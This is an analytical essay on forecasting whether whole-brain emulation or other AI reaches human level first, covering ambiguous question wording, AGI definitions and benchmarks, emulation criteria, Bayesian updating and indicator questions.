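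The other words are just as ambiguous. "Human" could mean a typical adult or an expert. "Capable of" could mean that a system has done something once or that it does it every time. "Core" might include learning a job over several months, or only reasoning that can be tested in an afternoon. An "entity" might be one model or hundreds of copies that check each other's work.

An emulation has to be "functioning, lasting, sane", and there is no test for these qualities either. The requirement applies only to emulations, so a de novo system could count even if it worked for an hour at a time and then lost track of what it was doing. But an emulation of someone of ordinary ability would be enough, while a de novo system has to match people in general.

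The criteria are also unclear about which date counts. The order depends on which effort succeeds first, but the rule for voiding the question in 2060 depends on whether either kind has been "successfully demonstrated". Suppose a company finished a human-level system in 2029 and kept it secret until 2031, and someone announced an emulation in 2030. Either could count as first, depending on whether the relevant date is completion or announcement. This matters only if the two arrive close together, and the forecast in the forum memo is a gap of only a year or two.

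### Whether AI is already there

The best-known argument that AI has reached human level is Chen, Belkin and colleagues' *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but according to the passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, people can still recognise clear cases of having general intelligence, such as humans, and of lacking it, such as pocket calculators. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way.

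An excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of the evidence for the claim that it does. In a Turing test in March 2025, human judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human. Models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped mathematicians prove theorems.

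The argument has become stronger since then. An AI agent can now do 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. SimpleBench has over 200 questions on everyday reasoning and was meant to show what ordinary people still do better than AI. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's makers have since crossed out the statement on their website that people outperform every model.

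The best evidence that AI has not reached human level is that it still fails unpredictably on questions people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these failures with achievements such as gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

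Part of that fall is arithmetic. Anyone who gets each question right 97% of the time, with random slips, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People make slips too, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a model's failure would be surprising. The exam is therefore good evidence that AI doesn't equal people at everything, every time, but weaker evidence that it doesn't equal them at most things.

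Memory is a more serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, made the same comparison but argued that people with such deficits are still generally intelligent. That is a fair point about what deserves to be called intelligent, but the 2016 question is about capabilities, and someone who can't form new memories lacks an important one.

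Several critics of the *Nature* article object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a big enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. He thinks we can reasonably judge humans by their behaviour because we know that they produce it in roughly the way we do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that engineers can already sufficiently explain what language models do as statistical text prediction, so only behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain would be evidence of general intelligence.

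Neither objection helps much with the 2016 question, which requires only that an entity equal people's capabilities, by any method. A working brain emulation would also fail Vannacci's test, even if it were a perfect copy of a person, because its makers would know every equation it ran on and those equations would fully account for its behaviour.

Other replies bear more directly on the forecasting problem. Daniel Story notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then treat it as bias when critics ask for bodily skills that humans have. Will Conner thinks they are too quick to dismiss the idea that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip matters because a system could have some general intelligence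 and still be worse than people at many things.

The 2016 criteria include the word "most", so it is reasonable to say that the systems of 2026 already meet them, at least compared with a typical adult on tasks that take a few hours. That is much harder to defend if the standard is all core abilities, or work that requires months of learning. The question was still open in October 2025, which suggests that Metaculus staff read it more strictly, though perhaps nobody had asked them to rule on it.

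### Five ways to fix the threshold

A question's author can remove some of this doubt by choosing a definite test, but different tests give different answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several kinds of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to decide whether it held under an economic definition.

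Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and some of the evidence quickly became outdated. The definition based on learning new skills relies on the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24%. By autumn 2026, Metaculus users expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 96.5%, though not necessarily under the competition's rules.

#### A battery of tests

Metaculus uses batteries of tests for its two main questions about the date of AGI. For the "weakly general" question, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that models had passed everything except the game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*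 (2026). The three passes came from three different models, though a newer one could presumably pass all three tests. The question was still open in autumn 2026, so the Atari game may be the only requirement left.

Barnett's question about the first general AI has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who ask difficult questions meant to expose it, answer at least 90% of questions correctly across many academic fields, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari. By mid-November 2026, the question's median date had moved to April 2030.

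This battery is too hard in some ways. An AI that could do every desk job would fail if nobody had connected it to a good enough robot, and an emulation of an ordinary person would probably fail the academic and programming tests. The battery may also be too easy, because passing four tests doesn't show that a system can do everything else. Seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. The rules also allow a credible statement from the developers to settle that question without a demonstration.

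#### A scored profile of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the theory behind most modern IQ tests. The abilities include general knowledge, reasoning, vision, hearing, speed, and three kinds of memory. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Unlike a single pass or fail, separate scores for each ability show where a system is weak.

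The total depends heavily on the method for combining the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from almost the same figures for GPT-5. An ordinary average gives 58%, while a harmonic mean, which low scores reduce sharply, gives about zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of stricter and more lenient methods and gives 24%. The geometric mean, one of the methods in between, gives 16%, but it would also give zero if Fourati had not replaced the zero for memory with a tiny positive number.

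Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. A pass mark of 100%, however, would be too strict. By their account, it represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, which most college graduates are not, so an emulation of a typical graduate would fall short of "human level". An emulation without the brain's slow learning rules would score zero on long-term memory, as GPT-5 did.

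#### A named judge

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants whether Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The median among all the experts was 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years.

A judge can weigh evidence that nobody thought of when writing the question, and will usually give an answer. But forecasters have to predict the opinion of one person, whose standards may change as AI improves. Bostrom was born in 1973, so he will almost certainly need to be replaced as judge of a question that runs to 2100, and his replacement may have different standards.

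#### An expert panel

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Part of the money that OpenAI owed Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depended on the verdict. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

A panel depends less on one person's views, but someone still has to choose its members. Aguilera Briones argues that any standard should come with a record of who wrote it, who profits from it, and who can change it. In this case, one company stood to gain from an early verdict and the other from a late one. The panel could also act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and it had no role in judging another company's model or an emulation. Manifold's smaller question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end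 of 2025?*, had the same problem. It relied on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such people biased.

#### An economic effect

OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly previously defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Tests based on the whole economy, like the one in Hanson's bet with Barnett, avoid that mistake, but they measure how widely people use a technology as well as what it can do.

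In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimates depended heavily on the criterion used. They gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100, but only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by then. In a later survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms society about as much. This was lower than the 20.5% chance they gave of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050.

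An economic test is an especially poor way to decide which technology came first. If emulation followed other AI by a year or two, both might exist long before either affected the economy enough to meet the test.

### When an emulation counts

It is just as hard to tell when someone has emulated a person. Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* probably has the most detailed rules, and its ten traders put the chance of an upload before 2040 at 10%. Two other Manifold markets, *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* and *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, use different standards.

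| Question | What the emulation must preserve | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Metaculus question | A functioning, lasting and sane person | No one named |
| Manifold, before 2040 | Ten or more verified memories, personality, and test scores within 5% of the original's | Three or more experts and two outside organisations, then the market's creator |
| Manifold, before 2045 | Memories, personality, consciousness and sense of self | A published statement with at least ten signatories who have PhDs |
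| Manifold, before 2100 | Psychological continuity and identity | More than 75% of philosophers of mind |

The 2040 market also requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's neurons, synapses and supporting cells. Nobody knows whether that is enough. A copy made from 80% of them would fail even if it behaved correctly, and a scan of 95% might miss something essential. The 5% limit on test scores may be too strict, since a living person's scores could easily vary that much from day to day. It would be better to test the person several times before the scan, which destroys the brain, and see whether the copy's scores fall within the same range.

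Recalling ten memories is a weak test if the developers could have found them in letters or social media. A language model trained on the person's diary would pass. The test should use memories that relatives can confirm but that appear in no record the developers have seen.

The 2040 market sets no minimum time for the emulation to keep working. Errors in the slow learning rules build up gradually, so an impressive first day would be weak evidence that the emulation works. But a long trial could be impractical on slow hardware. The 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons ran 120 times slower than a brain, and at that speed one month of experience would take about ten years. An emulation started in 2050 would finish a one-month trial in 2060, and the 2016 criteria don't specify which date would count.

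Philosophers are an odd choice of judge. One trader objected that they rely on intuition instead of data and can't even agree that dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, is false. The bigger problem is that they would be judging whether the original person survived, not whether the emulation worked. A copy could remember the person's life, do the person's old job and convince the whole family, while most philosophers still thought that the original had died. The market would then resolve as No, even though the emulation should count as a success when deciding which technology came first.

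Other markets also require consciousness. The one ending in 2045 requires people with PhDs to endorse the claim that someone's consciousness has moved to a computer, although no accepted test could show this. Manifold's *By what year will humanity successfully develop the first 'digital person'?* accepts either an emulation or another AI but requires leading experts to agree that it is sentient, so both technologies face the same obstacle. If a question about which comes first required consciousness only of the emulation, emulation would be less likely to win, even with the same technical progress.

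The developers' own announcement shouldn't be enough either, as the dispute over Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly showed.

### What a forecast on a vague question measures

Someone who is unsure how Metaculus will read the 2016 question should work out the chance that emulation comes first under each reading, multiply it by the chance that staff adopt that reading, and add up the results. Here is an example with three readings:

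| Reading of "human-level" | Chance that staff adopt it | Chance that emulation comes first | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI already meets the standard | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| AI must do nearly all cognitive tasks reliably | 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| AI must match people at everything, including months of learning and original research | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points |

The total is 2%. Using Sandberg's dates for emulation, the 1% and 8% correspond to yearly chances of very roughly 18% and 7% that other AI reaches human level, if it hasn't already.

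Two per cent is the right number to enter on Metaculus, but it is a weighted average across three readings, and isn't the chance of emulation coming first under any of them. Four fifths of it comes from the strictest reading, which this forecaster thinks is the least likely. If staff announced that no 2026 system qualifies, the first row would drop out and the other two would have weights of two thirds and one third. The forecast would then rise to 3.3%, even though nothing about brains or AI had changed.

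The same applies to the crowd's forecast. A prediction of 1.3% could mean that forecasters agree on what the question means and think emulation has a 1.3% chance. It could also mean that they think AI has already won, but see a one-in-six chance that staff will choose a reading under which it hasn't and emulation has an 8% chance. If one person enters 1% and another 8%, they may expect the same future and disagree only about what "most or all" means.

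The separate figures are more useful than the average for making decisions. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a world with emulations but no other human-level AI should choose the threshold that matters for that decision and use its probability. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that people with similar training and the same data often disagree widely about timelines even when they use the same definition, so clearer definitions would not end every disagreement.

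### A better-worded question

A clearer version could ask: "Will a copy of a particular person's brain pass the tests below before any other AI system does?" It could have these rules:

- **Ability:** On each of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, the other AI must score higher than the bottom quarter of 500 randomly chosen adults who take the same new tests. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. An answer counts only if the system, or the person, also gets three close variants right.
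- **Learning:** Both kinds of system must do an unfamiliar remote job for three months and remember what they have learned. For an emulation, this means three months of its own experience, at no less than a tenth of normal speed.
- **Copying:** The emulation must come from a scan of one person, score within the range that person showed in several earlier sittings, and recall events that relatives can confirm but that no record available to the developers contains.
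- **Judges:** Five named people decide by majority, with named replacements. None may have a financial interest in either technology. They review the public evidence every year and publish their reasons.
- **Date:** A system's date is the day it began the trial that it went on to pass. Secret systems don't count until someone tests them openly.
- **Start and end:** The judges rule on existing systems before the question opens, and it opens only if none has passed. If neither kind passes a trial that began before 2060, the question is void.

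The ability rule uses the bottom quarter because very few people are above average at everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, but a pass mark at the median would still exclude most people.

The cutoffs in these rules, the bottom quarter and three months, are arbitrary. The question will also settle too late for a forecaster who thinks that a brilliant AI with no long-term memory would already change the world. Developers may train on the tests, and leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, so somebody would have to pay for constant replacements, possibly until 2060.

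Judges will have the most trouble checking whether the emulation's behavior comes from the scan. Developers could train parts of the model to behave like the person, and the memory test would catch this only if their records of the person were incomplete. A more convincing check would be to shuffle the connections and see whether the model still behaves like the person. That is reasonable with a simulated fly, but with a human emulation it might create a damaged mind that could suffer, so the judges may have to do without it.

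## Keeping a running record of the probabilities

A useful record gives a reason for each change in the probability. Decades may pass before anyone can score a forecast of which technology comes first, and a careful forecaster will change it many times before then. A forecaster who writes down only "5%" one year and "2%" a few years later won't be able to tell whether the estimate fell because brains turned out to be harder to copy, because other AI got better, or because they had started to read the question differently.

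### Four causes of change

- **Time passes.** Another year ends with neither technology, which usually raises emulation's chance.
- **News about brains.** Scans get cheaper, for example, or researchers fail to predict how neurons behave from their anatomy. This changes the dates for emulation.
- **News about other AI.** Models start to do original research, or their progress stalls. This changes the dates for the rival.
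- **A new reading of "human-level".** The forecaster or the platform's staff settle on a stricter or looser standard.

One event can belong under two headings. If AI software made tracing neurons ten times cheaper, that would help emulation and also be a sign that other AI was improving. A forecaster who follows brain research closely may notice only the benefit to emulation.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good model for such a record because it lists the reasons for a changed forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had revised its time-horizon data, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder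 would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A reader who saw only the new date would have attributed the whole shift to faster progress, although part of it came from this lower requirement.

The record should also include the exact question being forecast. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's forecasters had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and they decided that from then on the dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A record for emulation should also state whether the forecast allows for a halt.

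### Recalculating a forecast from 2014

A forecaster could have started a record in 2014, using Sandberg's new dates for emulation and Müller and Bostrom's recent survey for AI. The survey results on the PT-AI conference website give median dates for human-level AI of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

The forecaster combines them with the competing-risks formula, counting the 20% of Sandberg's runs that never succeed as "never". For each period, they estimate the chance that AI has not arrived by the midpoint, using a straight line between the survey's dates. After the last survey date, they use half of the remaining chance, since AI could still arrive in any later year. The last two columns repeat the calculation with an illustrative AI curve for 2026 that gives 50% by 2030, 80% by 2040 and 95% by 2060.

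| Emulation arrives | Chance | AI still missing (survey) | Contribution | AI still missing (2026 curve) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 1.9% | 61% | 1.2 points | 35% | 0.7 points |
| 2040–2053 | 18.1% | 43% | 7.7 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 2053–2064 | 20% | 29% | 5.8 | 6% | 1.2 |
| 2064–2080 | 20% | 13% | 2.6 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| After 2080 | 20% | 5% | 1.0 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Never | 20% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
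| **Total** | | | **about 18%** | | **about 6%** |

Emulation's chance of coming first falls by two thirds, although both calculations use the same dates for emulation. The 12-point drop understates the effect of the news about AI. The survey gave AI about a 21% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If AI hasn't arrived by then, ruling out those earlier arrival dates raises the old forecast for emulation from 18% to 23%, so the news about AI lowered it by 17 points, to 6%.

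The forecaster could next record the other two causes. Suppose they add ten years to every emulation date, because nobody has started scanning brains on an industrial scale and because copying a particular person will take longer. Suppose they also think there is a 40% chance that today's AI already counts as human-level.

| Cause | What the forecaster changed | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of record | | 18% |
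| Time | Neither had arrived by the end of 2026 | 23% |
| Other AI | 2026 curve replaces the survey dates | 6% |
| Brains | Every emulation date is ten years later | 3% |
| Reading of "human-level" | 40% chance that existing AI qualifies | 2% |

How many points each update adds or removes depends on the order of the updates. If the forecaster had added the ten-year delay before changing the AI dates, the delay would have lowered emulation's probability by about eight points instead of fewer than three. The proportional change depends less on the order. The delay cuts the forecast by about a third in one order and a little under half in the other, so it is better to record that a piece of news nearly halved the forecast than that it took off three points.

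The starting figure of 18% depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats the two dates as independent, which they probably aren't. It also applies the survey's dates to the rival alone, but Müller and Bostrom asked about machines of any kind, so an emulation would have counted. If their respondents took this into account, the rival alone must come later than the dates they gave, and emulation's chance rises to roughly 25%. The dates also leave out anyone who clicked "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did when asked for the year by which AI would be 90% likely. Including them would move the rival's date even later. The choice of experts matters less, since the dates from the most-cited AI researchers give about 21%.

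The definition of human-level AI can matter far more than any of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which AGI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, they expected it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining this forecast with Sandberg's original dates gives emulation about a 35% chance of coming first.

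That isn't a good reason to write down 35%. An emulation of an ordinary person would fail the same test, so the two technologies would be held to different standards. The panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of AI. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

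### Updating on a single piece of news

A forecaster can update the probability that emulation will come first without redoing the whole calculation for every news story. Bayes' rule gives the new probability from the old one and a single ratio, the probability of the news if emulation will come first divided by its probability if emulation won't.

The rule is simplest in odds. A 2% forecast that emulation comes first means odds of 2 to 98. If evidence is three times likelier in futures where emulation comes first than in futures where it doesn't, the odds become 6 to 98, and the new forecast is 6 divided by 104, or about 5.8%. Emulation is still very unlikely, even though the evidence favours it three to one, because its starting probability was so low.

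The ratio itself is a judgement. Suppose the news is that, by the end of 2030, governments have committed $10 billion to scanning a human brain. The forecaster might give this a 30% chance in futures where emulation comes first and a 10% chance in the others. With both figures written down, they can also update if 2031 begins and no such programme exists. That outcome had a 70% chance in the first set of futures and a 90% chance in the second, so the forecast that emulation comes first should fall from 2% to 1.6%.

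That second update is easy to forget because nobody reports that a programme has failed to appear. A forecaster who raises the probability after good news but doesn't lower it when none comes will slowly become too optimistic about emulation.

Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Two pieces of news that each favour emulation three to one would raise a probability of 2% to 15.5%, but only if the second would still favour emulation three to one once the forecaster knew about the first. A company's video and its technical account of the same simulated fly are close to one piece of evidence.

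People also tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Most news about brain emulation is weak evidence. If the fly video was 1.1 times as likely in futures where emulation comes first as in other futures, it should have moved a 2% forecast to 2.2%. An enforced international ban on training more capable AI would be strong evidence, and a forecaster who moved only from 2% to 3% in response would be underreacting.

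### Why a sound forecast has no predictable drift

If a forecaster expects to think next year that emulation's chance is 1%, they should say 1% now. More exactly, today's forecast should equal the average of all the forecasts they might make next year, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In the example of the brain-scanning programme, the forecast had a 10.4% chance of moving to 5.8% and an 89.6% chance of moving to 1.6%, which gives a weighted average of 2%.

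The rule allows a forecast to be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose a 10% forecast will go to 1% with probability 10/11 and to 100% with probability 1/11. The forecast is very likely to fall, but it is still sound because the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 10%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was. They compare two quantities:

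- **Movement** is the square of each change in the forecast, added up over time.
- **Uncertainty** is p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For a sound forecaster, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, so people should change their minds only as much as they are learning. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

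| Forecast goes to | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10/11 | 0.0081 | 0.0099 |
| 100% | 1/11 | 0.81 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.081** | **0.009** |

Uncertainty falls by 0.09 − 0.009 = 0.081 on average, the same as the movement. The two are equal whenever the new forecast, q, averages out at the old one, p, because both then equal the average of q² minus p².

A forecaster who goes from 10% to 1% and back ten times has a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of 0.162 and is as uncertain as at the start. Enough movement is a sign that something is wrong with the forecasts. If a sound forecaster starts at 2%, their total movement will exceed 0.39 less than 5% of the time. Forty changes of ten percentage points each would exceed that.

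Forecasters usually seem to change their probabilities too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied over 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once the researchers had removed very rapid price changes.

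### What a smooth decline shows

The Metaculus forecast on the 2016 question went from 5% to 2%, then 1.5%, then 1.3%. A reader might conclude that the forecasters were too slow and should have anticipated the decline and gone straight to 1.3%. The squared changes between these readings add up to only 0.0009, while uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), fell by 0.035, nearly forty times as much.

But one smooth decline can't prove bias. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of getting through the remaining 100 days without one, each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning by about half a point. If he wins, the forecast has risen steadily for 100 days with a total movement of about 0.003, a hundredth of the fall in uncertainty, and every forecast was correct. The large movements happen in the other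 half of cases, when he makes a gaffe and his chance drops to zero in a day.

Something similar could be true of emulation. Suppose that when the forecast was 5%, it could realistically either slide slowly to 1.3% as AI improved or jump to 25% if AI progress stalled. A sound forecast would then slide 84% of the time. The slide we saw would be the more likely outcome, and it would look like drift only because the jump didn't happen. The published readings are also years apart, so they would miss any rises and falls in between.

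Testing a forecaster for bias takes many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only on sets of forecasts whose total movement is at least 3. A sound forecast that starts at 2% should produce about 0.02 of movement on average by the time the question is settled, so the test would need about 150 settled questions like this one. A forecast that starts at 50% should produce 0.25 on average, so a dozen would be enough. That is one reason to keep short-term questions in the record alongside the long-term one.

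### Indicator questions and conditional trees

An indicator question can be answered soon, and its answer is evidence about a longer-term question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* traces one version of the idea to Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who proposed using clusters of short-term questions to get early signs of which imagined future is emerging.

The hard part is choosing questions whose answers would change anyone's forecast. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a method for this at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, first asking for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events, each with at least a 10% chance of happening, would change that number most, and what the new number would be. The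 answers form a conditional tree, in which each branch is an event that happens or doesn't, and each path ends in a revised forecast. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

Superforecasters then rated the most promising questions by "value of information". This measures how much an answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about the final question on average, as a percentage of the largest possible reduction. Indicator questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

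One of the popular questions in the comparison was the 2016 Metaculus question on whether brain emulation comes first. The superforecasters' answers imply that learning the outcome would remove just 0.23% of their uncertainty about extinction. The best indicator, whether an AI disaster kills over a million people and governments fail to respond effectively, would remove 6.3%.

These scores are rough. Only eight superforecasters took part, and one person's strong opinion accounts for much of the top score. For the 2030 questions, the value people implied in about a minute had almost no correlation with the value they implied two months later after about 20 minutes' thought, so a forecaster choosing indicators for emulation shouldn't rely on first impressions.

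The same measure shows that a dramatic event can be a poor indicator of whether emulation will come first. Watching for the $10 billion brain-scanning programme would remove, on average, about 3% of the uncertainty in a 2% forecast. An event with a 1% chance if emulation will come first and a 0.1% chance if it won't would be much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of ten to one instead of three to one. But watching for it would remove only about 0.3% of the uncertainty, because it will almost certainly not happen.

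Unlike a list of indicators, a conditional tree shows how events combine. This one uses illustrative numbers for the scanning programme and a halt to more capable AI, both by the end of 2030.

| Halt to other AI? | Brain-scanning programme? | Chance of both answers | Emulation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 9.6% | 3% |
| No | No | 86.4% | 1.3% |

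The weighted average of the last column is 2%. If the forecaster knows that the programme is going ahead but not whether there is a halt, the forecast rises to about 6%. In 2031, however, forecasters will know whether there is a halt, and the right figure will be 20% if there is one and 3% if there isn't. Money for brain scanning matters most when other AI is delayed.

Some forecasting sites already support questions of this kind. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asked the public to forecast the extinction question both with and without each of four of the indicators. Metaculus also lets people link a yes-or-no event to a date, so someone could ask when the first human emulation will arrive if there is a halt and if there isn't. Comparing the two dates would show whether forecasters expect a halt to delay emulation as well.

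Short-term questions also let people check whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so their short-term records give little reason to prefer one group's long-term dates over the other's.

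### Events that should move the forecast

A forecaster can decide in advance which developments should prompt a review of the probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends concrete triggers for reassessing AI timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. The list below gives triggers for reassessing whether brain emulation or another kind of AI will reach human level first.

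| Event | Direction for emulation's chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon stops growing for two years | Up | A slow rival gives emulation its best chance |
| AI invents a training method as good as a recent human one it has never seen | Down | It removes one of the main reasons to expect a delay in other AI |
| Governments enforce a halt on more capable AI but exempt brain research | Up, by a lot | The rival stops while emulation continues |
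| A simulated insect forms lasting memories, and loses its normal behaviour when researchers shuffle its wiring | Up | The learning rules work, and the wiring does the job |
| After years of well-funded attempts, software still can't predict from a scan how neurons behave | Down | The earliest dates for human emulation depend on this |
| A factory for scanning whole brains opens by the early 2030s | Up | Industrial-scale research has begun |
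| No such factory exists by 2040 | Down | Most of the early dates are gone |
| Metaculus staff rule that no existing AI is human-level | Up | The loosest reading drops out |
| Metaculus staff accept an existing AI as human-level | To zero | The question is over |

The more surprising an event is, the more it should change the forecast. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. A forecaster who already expects this should barely change their probabilities when it happens. If the horizon is still below 80 hours at the end of 2028, they should raise the probability that emulation reaches human level first.

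How a result was achieved can also affect whether it raises or lowers a probability. A complete map of a mouse's brain would normally raise the probability that emulation comes first. But if an AI system had designed the microscopes, run the laboratory and traced the neurons with hardly any human help, the map would mainly be evidence that other AI was about to reach human level, or already had. The probability that emulation comes first would then fall, even though emulation itself would be closer.
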